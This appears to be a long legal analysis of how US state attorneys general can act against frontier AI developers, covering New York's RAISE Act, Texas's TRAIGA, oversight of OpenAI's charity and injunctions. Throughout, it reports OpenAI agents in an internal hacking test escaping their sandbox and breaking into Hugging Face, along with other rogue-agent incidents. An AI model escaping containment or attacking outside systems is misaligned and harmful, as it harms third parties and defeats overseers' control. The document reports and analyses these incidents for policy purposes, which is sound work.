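New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The attorney general therefore cannot use it against OpenAI over the July 2026 attack.

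The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. It adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company's first violation can cost it at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. Three violations like those the Midas Project alleges would cost up to $7 million under the amended act, compared with $70 million under the original.

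New York still goes further than California in several respects. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their safety practices "in detail". They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they can't delay the report until they have finished investigating. If the act had applied in July and the attack had qualified, OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July at the latest.

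Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office must consider passing them on to the attorney general. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and people the state can contact, and they share the cost of running the office. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, without going to the attorney general.

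New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same dispute there. But the office can write rules requiring developers to report or publish more information, and it might use this power to ask about near misses. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately limited mandatory incident reports to more serious events, and a court would have to decide how far the office's power extends.

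### Texas's TRAIGA

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) regulates the purposes for which people build and use AI. It doesn't require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents. It bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans doing so with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Other bans, such as one on scoring citizens by their social behavior, apply only to government bodies.

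It is very hard to prove that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot intended it to cause harm. ChatGPT may give a teenager dangerous advice, but OpenAI did not build it to encourage suicide. This may be why Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI in October under the state's consumer-protection and children's online safety laws rather than a law that requires proof of intent.

TRAIGA would also have slowed the Texas attorney general down, because he must give a company written notice of the alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. If the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, he can't sue. This helps a company that made an honest mistake, but it also lets a company break the law until somebody notices.

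A company that doesn't cure the violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers the violation curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if not. A continuing violation carries a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. At the top daily rate, the total penalty would exceed SB 53's $1 million maximum after 25 days.

TRAIGA's investigative power is more useful to the attorney general than its prohibitions. He can issue a civil investigative demand after one complaint through his website. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that he needs neither reasonable suspicion nor probable cause. He can demand descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards, plus any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. A Texas parent's complaint about a chatbot could therefore lead to a demand for internal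 test results.

The act does little against unsafe internal testing. It bars civil penalties over a system the company has not deployed, which would protect OpenAI's prototype. A company also can't be liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. This rule is sensible, because companies might otherwise avoid looking for problems. The act also bans encouraging a person to commit a crime, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face themselves.

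### Illinois and Colorado

SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aimed instead to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. As passed, it required developers of these systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to inform their customers about the risks. It could apply, for example, to a frontier developer that sold a model for screening job applicants, but not to one whose agents broke into another company's servers.

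### Small penalties and useful disclosures

SB 53's penalties are too small to deter the largest developers on their own. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. A company may accept the fine if skipping a safety assessment lets it release a model a week earlier.

The main argument for these laws is that they produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. This should make later lawsuits easier, because a published framework contains specific commitments on the subjects that matter in a case about unsafe testing, and a company could hardly dismiss them as puffery. A company that redacts part of a published document must keep the full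 version for five years, so an attorney general can subpoena it.

The Midas Project's accusations are early support for this view. A small nonprofit with no subpoena power compared OpenAI's published commitments with its published reports and identified ratings that seemed to be missing. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have called the ratings a voluntary goal.

Letting companies write their own commitments weakens these laws. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that the choice of rules is "totally up to them". A developer that expects lawsuits may promise less, and SB 53 lets it weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger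 thresholds, according to KQED. Larger penalties could give companies more reason to keep their promises vague, unless legislators also set minimum standards for the frameworks.

Incident reports have so far added much less to the public evidence. They are exempt from public records requests, and California's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027. Johnson (2025) noted in CalMatters that the summary will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved. An attorney general in another state could not use it to identify which company to investigate. A lower reporting threshold would probably help enforcement more than a higher fine, because the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only from the two companies' own announcements.

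## Powers over charities and company charters

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a power over OpenAI that those of other states mostly lack, because a charity controls the company. They can use it without identifying a customer who was misled or a third party who was harmed. In October 2025, they used it to negotiate the terms on which OpenAI became a more conventional business. No charity controls any of the other large American developers, so the power is of little use against the rest of the industry.

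### How charity supervision works

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

A nonprofit's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose and can't switch to another just because it is also worthwhile. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court held that a nonprofit could not lease out its hospital and spend the rent on medical clinics, because its founding documents committed it to running a hospital.

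A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, so the attorney general acts for its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities under a statute that also covers out-of-state nonprofits with business or assets in California.

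An attorney general who finds that directors have misused a charity's assets can sue to recover them. New York's attorney general sued Donald Trump's charitable foundation in 2018, and the foundation agreed to dissolve. A judge later ordered Trump to pay $2 million for letting his presidential campaign use the foundation.

An attorney general does better to act before a restructuring, because a court can't easily recover assets that investors have already bought. The attorney general therefore reviews the plan, checks that the charity is getting fair value and sues if the plan would abandon the charity's purpose. A company trying to raise money can't comfortably wait years for the lawsuit to end, so it has good reason to negotiate.

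### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. California's inquiry lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

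Members of the public generally can't sue over a charity's assets, so OpenAI's critics petitioned the attorneys general instead. In April 2025, about 60 groups asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to go to court to account for OpenAI's charitable assets before any restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). More than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged California and Delaware to intervene, Fortune reported. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired and then rehired Sam Altman.

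In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the first plan and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new for-profit company. Delaware attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI accused the April petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

In September, while still reviewing the new plan, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who had used chatbots. They said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

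On this theory, an unsafe product could breach charity law as well as consumer law. No court has tested the theory against OpenAI. Directors have wide discretion over how to pursue a charity's purpose, so a judge would be unlikely to treat every dangerous answer from ChatGPT as a misuse of charitable assets. The states would have a stronger case if they could show the directors knowingly put revenue ahead of safety.

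### The October 2025 terms

On 27 October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in a memorandum of understanding with its nonprofit (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" with similar conditions the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

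| Subject | Terms of California's memorandum |
|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit's board reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety, and can require precautions up to halting a release |
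| Committee chair | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all of the company's board meetings |
| Resources | The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge; if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides |
| Information | Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and certain nonprofit directors twice a year |
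| Notice | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside California |
| Public reporting | The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year |
| Disputes | The San Francisco Superior Court decides them |

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. If OpenAI broke a promise, California would have to ask the San Francisco court to enforce it. Its only parties are the nonprofit and the attorney general, although many of the promises concern what the for-profit company will do. The state would probably have to act against the nonprofit first and argue that it should have made the company comply.

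The notice period gives California's attorney general three weeks to examine a plan, at the nonprofit's expense, and decide whether to sue, but it doesn't include a power to veto the plan. The nonprofit's board is also free to give up its controlling shares. This could become important when OpenAI sells shares to the public, because new investors may want more control.

Bonta gave up little in return. He promised not to object, but only if OpenAI had given his office accurate information and left out no material facts. He reserved all his rights, and the memorandum doesn't affect litigation on other subjects.

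### What the terms allow after the Hugging Face incident

Neither state is publicly known to have accused OpenAI of breaking the 2025 terms. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served the company with an investigative subpoena after the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation, but its caption cites no charity law.

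The requirement to consider only the mission seems the most relevant to the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, argues that the states meant to cover decisions such as how soon to restart the hacking tests in July. However, the memorandum requires the company to put a rule for directors in its charter, and the campaign acknowledges that the charter contains one. If engineers or managers restarted the tests without consulting any director, OpenAI can argue that nobody bound by the rule made the decision.

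The states could argue instead that the directors failed to supervise the company. Delaware courts rarely accept such claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's directors can point to the Safety and Security Committee, so the states would need evidence that the committee ignored warnings or never received them.

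It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. Either state could subpoena the committee's minutes, which would help settle this. The committee's authority covers "model development", which should include internal tests. Its express power to halt a release would not have helped with a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but its wider power to require precautions could reasonably include stopping a test. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

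Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony weakens that criticism. But delaying a finished model is much easier for a committee of part-time directors than supervising thousands of experiments.

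The quarterly meetings give California another argument in its dispute with OpenAI over information, because the company promised to provide "timely information about its operations" for them. If OpenAI's managers met with Bonta's office in the summer of 2026 and didn't mention that agents had been escaping since May, Bonta could call that a breach. But the promise covers less than a subpoena does, since it doesn't entitle the state to internal logs or emails.

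### Petitions to enforce or reopen the deal

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) called the restructuring "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group's September 2026 review found that OpenAI was complying, or presumably complying, with most of the terms, but listed three as "potentially noncompliant": the rule on safety decisions, the resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the company's directors.

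The concern about resources is the best supported of the three. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what resources it needs, so a shortage of staff may be the directors' own choice. An attorney general could press them to ask for more.

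The nonprofit's directors may have little desire to challenge the company, because nearly all of them also sit on its board. In September, Kolter was the only one who did not. The terms gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who was not on the company's board. California's version says this must be a "current" director, so recruiting somebody new might not satisfy it.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal in early May 2026 because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). A jury then rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Later that month the coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chip company Cerebras, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs'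 ties*. Cerebras lists Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and OpenAI board member Adam D'Angelo among its investors, and the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing".

The coalition relies on a California statute about charities that do business with their own directors. OpenAI could reply that its directors answer to Delaware law, as the memorandum provides. The coalition also asked whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from Bonta's office. This may matter more, because Bonta's promise not to object would no longer hold if OpenAI had left out a material fact. Even then, a judge would probably be reluctant to undo a completed restructuring and might instead order repayment or stronger oversight.

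In July, two members of the coalition also used *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) to call on the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to act.

When the attorneys general announced the deal, Bonta said its terms would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security" and that both offices would continue to hold OpenAI accountable. Neither is publicly known to have agreed to reopen the deal. They probably obtained more control over OpenAI's boards than a judge would have ordered after a long lawsuit, but the deal gives them few ways to check whether the boards use that control.

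### Public benefit corporations and ordinary companies

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Delaware law requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They don't have to put the public benefit first, even on safety. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission because its charter and its deal with the states require it.

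Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must generally own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million worth of shares if it is publicly traded. The statute gives the attorney general no role. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust help choose the company's board. Delaware's attorney general might claim some authority over the trust if a court considered it charitable, but nobody has tested this. Authority over the trust would not make Anthropic's own assets charitable.

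A public benefit corporation can also give up that status. Musk's xAI started as one in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are ordinary for-profit companies. If one of them funds a charitable foundation, an attorney general can supervise the foundation's money but not the company's AI research.

### Why revoking a charter is rare

A state that grants a corporation its charter can ask a court to revoke it. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to do so for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. In principle, this power covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not SpaceX, which is chartered in Texas. California can't dissolve a Delaware corporation, although it may be able to stop one from doing business in California.

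Courts hesitate to dissolve a large organization because doing so punishes employees, customers and investors who did nothing wrong. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit chartered in New York, alleging that its executives had spent its money on themselves. In 2022 the judge dismissed the request for dissolution, partly because other remedies could address the alleged wrongdoing, but let the rest of the case continue.

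Dissolution may also fail to stop the conduct. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Company* (1890), New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of a company that had joined a sugar monopoly. The monopoly's owners reorganized it under a New Jersey charter the following year and stayed in business. Whoever bought a dissolved AI developer's models and computers could likewise continue its work under another state's charter. If a court dissolved OpenAI's nonprofit, its assets would have to go to a similar charity, which might supervise OpenAI's for-profit company less closely.

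## Cease-and-desist letters, injunctions and settlements

An attorney general who wants an AI company to stop doing something usually begins with a letter. If the company refuses, the state can ask a judge for an injunction or, in a few states, issue a binding order itself. Many disputes end in an agreement. A company breaks no law just by ignoring a letter, so news reports that call all of these "orders" are misleading.

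| | Who issues it | Does it bind? | If the company refuses | How the company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cease-and-desist letter | The attorney general | No | The state can investigate or sue | It usually has nothing to appeal, though it may be able to ask a court to declare its conduct lawful |
| Administrative cease-and-desist order | An agency or official whom a statute empowers | Yes | Penalties or a court action to enforce the order and, in some states, prosecution | At a hearing, where the statute provides one, then in court |
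| Injunction | A judge | Yes | Contempt of court, usually punished by fines | By opposing the request, then by appealing |
| Agreed order, or consent judgment | A judge, on terms that the state and the company negotiated | Yes | Contempt of court | It gave up most objections by agreeing, but can ask the judge to change the terms if circumstances change |

A cease-and-desist letter can still matter in a later lawsuit, because a company that continues the conduct after receiving one will struggle to claim that it didn't know of the problem. In Florida, the letter could help the state prove the willful violation that civil penalties require.

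### States that can issue their own orders

Georgia's attorney general can issue a binding order without suing. Under the state's Fair Business Practices Act, after giving a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the office can order it to stop an unfair or deceptive practice and impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. Maryland gives a similar power to the Consumer Protection Division of its attorney general's office. Missouri's attorney general can issue a short-term order after telling the company which section of the law it has allegedly violated, and anyone who knowingly disobeys the order commits a felony.

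The attorneys general of California, New York, Texas and Iowa must go to court under their main consumer-protection statutes. Florida's statute allows cease-and-desist orders through an administrative process, but Attorney General James Uthmeier took OpenAI to court instead.

An administrative order can lawfully prohibit only conduct that the underlying statute covers. If Georgia ordered OpenAI to stop an internal test, the company could object, first at the hearing and then in court, that no consumer was involved. An administrative order is better suited to a simple practice, such as a false claim on a sign-up page.

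### The letters to OpenAI and xAI

In the August 2026 letter led by the Iowa Attorney General, the signatories asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". They took this description from OpenAI's account of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They wrote that such tests would pose an imminent risk of serious harm "unless and until" OpenAI showed it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". They didn't explain what would count as proof or who would judge it.

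On 16 January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop making sexualized images of women and children or helping others to make them. Users had been using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs into these images and posting them on X, the social network that xAI owned.

| | California to xAI, 16 January 2026 | Fifteen states to OpenAI, 3 August 2026 |
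|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop creating or facilitating sexual images of minors and of adults who did not consent | Stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking |
| Legal basis | California's civil law on digitally created sexual images, its criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, and its Unfair Competition Law | State and federal law in general, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes |
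| Deadline | Stop immediately and show within five days what steps the company had taken | Stop immediately, with no date for a reply |
| Response | X had announced restrictions on editing photographs of real people two days earlier | OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and a technical report, and later slowed model development |
| Result | The investigation continued | OpenAI is not publicly known to have agreed to stop the tests; Alabama issued a subpoena |

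X announced restrictions before Bonta sent his letter to xAI, so the letter did not cause them. The restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters reported in February that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when reporters told it those people had not consented. Bonta's office was still investigating that month.

Bonta nevertheless had clear legal grounds for his demand. California law prohibits some of these images outright, and the people in them are identifiable victims. The main dispute would be whether xAI was responsible for what its users asked Grok to make. California had recently strengthened its position by extending its civil law to companies that knowingly help others create such images.

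No comparable state law forbids a company from testing how well its own model can hack. The 15 states were therefore asking OpenAI to give up a lawful activity because the company had done it badly. Consumer-protection law is a poor basis for this demand because the tests involved no customers.

Public nuisance would have been a better basis because a court can stop a lawful activity if a company conducts it dangerously, but the signatories didn't mention it. They wrote that OpenAI's products may pose "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm", which is close to what a plaintiff must show to get an injunction, so they may have been preparing for a lawsuit.

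Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, signed the August letter but is not publicly known to have used her power to issue an order. Before issuing one, she would have to identify the section of Missouri's consumer law that the tests violated, which the 15 signatories avoided doing.

### Would stopping the tests make the public safer?

A lab that stops testing how well its models can hack may release a dangerous one without knowing it. A criminal who got around a model's filters could use its full abilities, so testing with the filters on could understate the danger.

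A halt could also create a conflict with California law. The framework that OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 commits the company to rating each new model for cyber offense. If OpenAI obeyed the 15 states and released new models without those ratings, it could violate SB 53. To avoid that, it would have to delay new models, find a safer way to rate them or weaken its framework.

These objections are strong against a permanent ban on hacking tests but much weaker against a short pause to repair the sandbox, and the signatories did leave OpenAI a way to resume. A pause would leave little danger unmeasured if OpenAI also held back new models until it had tested them. But the signatories didn't ask for that, so OpenAI could have complied with their letter and still released models untested, which would probably have been worse for the public than careful testing.

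A better demand would have required OpenAI to run a hacking test before releasing any model, and to have an outside expert, perhaps METR or Redwood Research, check the sandbox and the monitoring before running the test.

OpenAI seems to have kept measuring its models' hacking ability. It assessed GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which covers cybersecurity. Those assessments may have been gentler than the July test, so they don't prove that OpenAI rejected the states' demand.

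### Florida's request to halt model development

On 28 September 2026, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier asked the Highlands County Circuit Court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. He filed the motion in the lawsuit he had brought in June.

Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that a federal judge had just sent the case back to that court after OpenAI's side moved it to federal court. The judge held that Florida's consumer claims did not belong in federal court merely because they relied on a violation of federal law. A Florida judge will therefore decide the motion under Florida's rules, which are easier for the state.

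Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes what Uthmeier wants the judge to stop:

- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- making ChatGPT seem human, for example by having it use first-person language;
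- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The halt to new models would last until OpenAI had additional safety measures in place, according to Kveglis (2026) in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the guardrails would have to come from a third party and that Uthmeier wants the order to cover Sam Altman as well as the company.

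Uthmeier cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. His broadest evidence is a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior by AI models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total also covers two companies, so it is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's agents have endangered anyone.

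The motion came three days after OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI and Altman have publicly endorsed the kind of restraint he is seeking: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the entire industry.

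Pusateri's statement was a public response, not a legal brief. OpenAI's arguments to the court against the injunction are not publicly known, and no ruling was publicly known as of early December 2026.

### What a state must show to get an injunction

A judge usually decides whether to grant a temporary injunction before seeing all the evidence. In Florida, the party asking for one must ordinarily show four things:

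1. it has a substantial likelihood of winning the case;
2. it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. a later award of money or another ordinary legal remedy would not be enough;
4. the injunction would serve the public interest.

Federal courts use a similar test that also weighs the hardship to each side. Elon Musk failed to meet it in March 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business while his lawsuit continued.

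In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes before the other side can respond. In a private case about software updates, the Vermont Judiciary quotes a rule requiring the applicant to show "immediate and irreparable injury" through specific, sworn facts. Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction instead, so OpenAI should have a chance to answer before the judge rules.

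Some states make it easier for the government to get an injunction when a statute authorizes one, on the theory that the legislature has already decided that violations harm the public. Florida courts generally don't require the state to prove irreparable harm in such cases, and the state's consumer-protection statute lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone who has violated or is likely to violate it.

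California has a related rule from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county tried to stop a company from accepting certain waste at a disposal site. If a statute or ordinance authorizes the injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can overcome the presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge must then compare the actual harm to each side. Bonta could use this rule if he asked for a temporary injunction in his Unfair Competition Law case against OpenAI.

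The easier test doesn't help a state whose statute doesn't cover the conduct it is challenging. Florida still has to show that it is likely to prove unfair or deceptive conduct. It would also have to meet the ordinary four-part test for any part of the injunction that rests only on its nuisance or negligence claims.

### How Florida's requests compare with the test

Florida has the best chance of winning an injunction on false statements and children's data. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT protects children by default and the evidence shows otherwise, an order to stop making that statement would burden the company little. OpenAI also has no legitimate interest in collecting data from young children without the consent that the law requires. The judge would still have to describe the forbidden conduct specifically, because OpenAI could not know how to obey a general order to stop "misrepresenting"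 safety.

A request to keep every minor off ChatGPT is harder to justify, because a judge could instead order better age checks or stronger protections for teenagers, which would still let a 17-year-old use the chatbot for homework. Orders that cut people off from a chatbot also raise free-speech objections, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) noted about a private plaintiff's request that a court end one user's access.

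The request about first-person language would be easy to enforce, since anyone could check whether ChatGPT uses the word "I". But Florida would need evidence that the word itself misleads or harms people, as most users know they are talking to software. Florida has a better case against features that prolong conversations with vulnerable users, because it could use OpenAI's data to show what those features do.

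Florida's request to halt new models is the weakest of its requests. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its complaint on 1 June, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and described the case as being about ChatGPT "as used in Florida". A temporary injunction is meant to protect the plaintiff's position on the claims it has made, so Florida would probably have to add a claim about internal testing and then show that consumer law covers it.

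Florida also needs evidence that a judge can rely on. News reports about rogue agents are mostly hearsay, but OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is the company's own statement, so the state should be able to use it against OpenAI. The report shows that OpenAI lost control of some hacking tests, but not that every new model is dangerous to develop. A judge who found the tests unsafe could restrict them without stopping all other work.

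The public interest is difficult to assess because both continuing OpenAI's hacking tests and stopping them carry risks. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises, which they said could injure whales. The US Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits because the public interest in realistic training outweighed the possible harm to the animals. It also held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough for an injunction. OpenAI could compare its tests to the Navy's exercises, but its case would be weaker than the Navy's because courts give military judgments special respect and Hugging Face has already suffered a break-in.

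OpenAI paused training voluntarily, so it would have trouble claiming that any interruption would be disastrous. But it resumed within a week, and a court-ordered halt could last for months while competitors kept working. The resumption also prevents OpenAI from arguing that the judge has nothing left to stop.

Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI has endorsed his request is politically useful but legally weak, because a company can support rules for every AI developer and still oppose an order that applies only to itself. If OpenAI wanted the injunction, its lawyers could agree to one.

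A mistaken injunction could be very expensive for OpenAI. A private plaintiff normally has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction was wrong, but Florida judges can excuse the state from posting one. This gives a judge another reason to prefer a narrow order. OpenAI may also challenge the court's power over its work in California. In 2025, it relied partly on doubts about jurisdiction when it opposed a private plaintiff's request for a restraining order.

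If the judge grants any part of the motion, OpenAI can appeal immediately but must obey the order unless a court suspends it. If the judge denies the motion, Florida can still ask for a permanent injunction after a trial.

### Settlements

A state and a company can settle before or after the state sues. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company promises in writing to change its conduct, usually without admitting wrongdoing. New York calls this an assurance of discontinuance. If the company breaks its promise, the state often has to bring a new case, but in states such as Texas it can use the breach as initial proof that the company violated the consumer-protection statute. The company then has to rebut that proof.

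In September 2024, Texas used an assurance against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals AI software for summarizing patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. A frontier developer that publishes safety test results could reasonably make the same kind of promise.

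In a consent judgment, a judge turns the agreed terms into a court order. This gives the state a quicker remedy than an ordinary assurance, because the state can ask the same judge to hold the company in contempt instead of starting a new case. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California falls between the two. The state can ask a court to enforce it, but OpenAI would be in contempt only if a judge had first ordered it to comply and it then failed to do so.

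Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety, reached in August 2026, nearly three years after the states sued, is the best recent measure of how much money states can obtain by agreement. A statute such as Iowa's may limit what one state can win at trial, but a company that settles with many states pays to end all their cases and to avoid the risk of a far larger jury award.

OpenAI should not expect to pay the same amount as Meta, since its products, users and conduct are different. But the states suing it can point to the Meta settlement as evidence that a large technology company preferred a very expensive agreement to further litigation. The states also have a reason to negotiate, because a judge may reject their more ambitious demands, including Florida's request for a halt to new models.

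An agreement could include conditions that no statute clearly lets the states impose. OpenAI could promise to let an outside expert inspect its sandboxes before hacking tests, and to tell attorneys general about every containment failure, including those below SB 53's reporting threshold. Iowa might struggle to persuade a court that its consumer law covers a test in San Francisco, but it could enforce a promise OpenAI had made to it if OpenAI had also agreed to supervision by an Iowa court.

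If the states settled with OpenAI before trial, they would give up a ruling on whether consumer law or nuisance law covers unsafe testing, so the next attorney general to sue a lab would face the same uncertainty. Much of the evidence might also remain secret. A state can limit this secrecy by insisting that the company publish its incident records, with details that would help hackers removed.

Facebook's experience shows how hard it can be to supervise a technology company under an agreed order. In 2012 the company, now called Meta, settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy practices and agreed to outside assessments every two years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to resolve allegations that it had violated that order. Assessments every two years would be too slow for AI agents, which can cause harm within days, so states that settle with a lab would need prompt incident reports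 and the right to inspect its logs.

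## Criminal investigations and referrals

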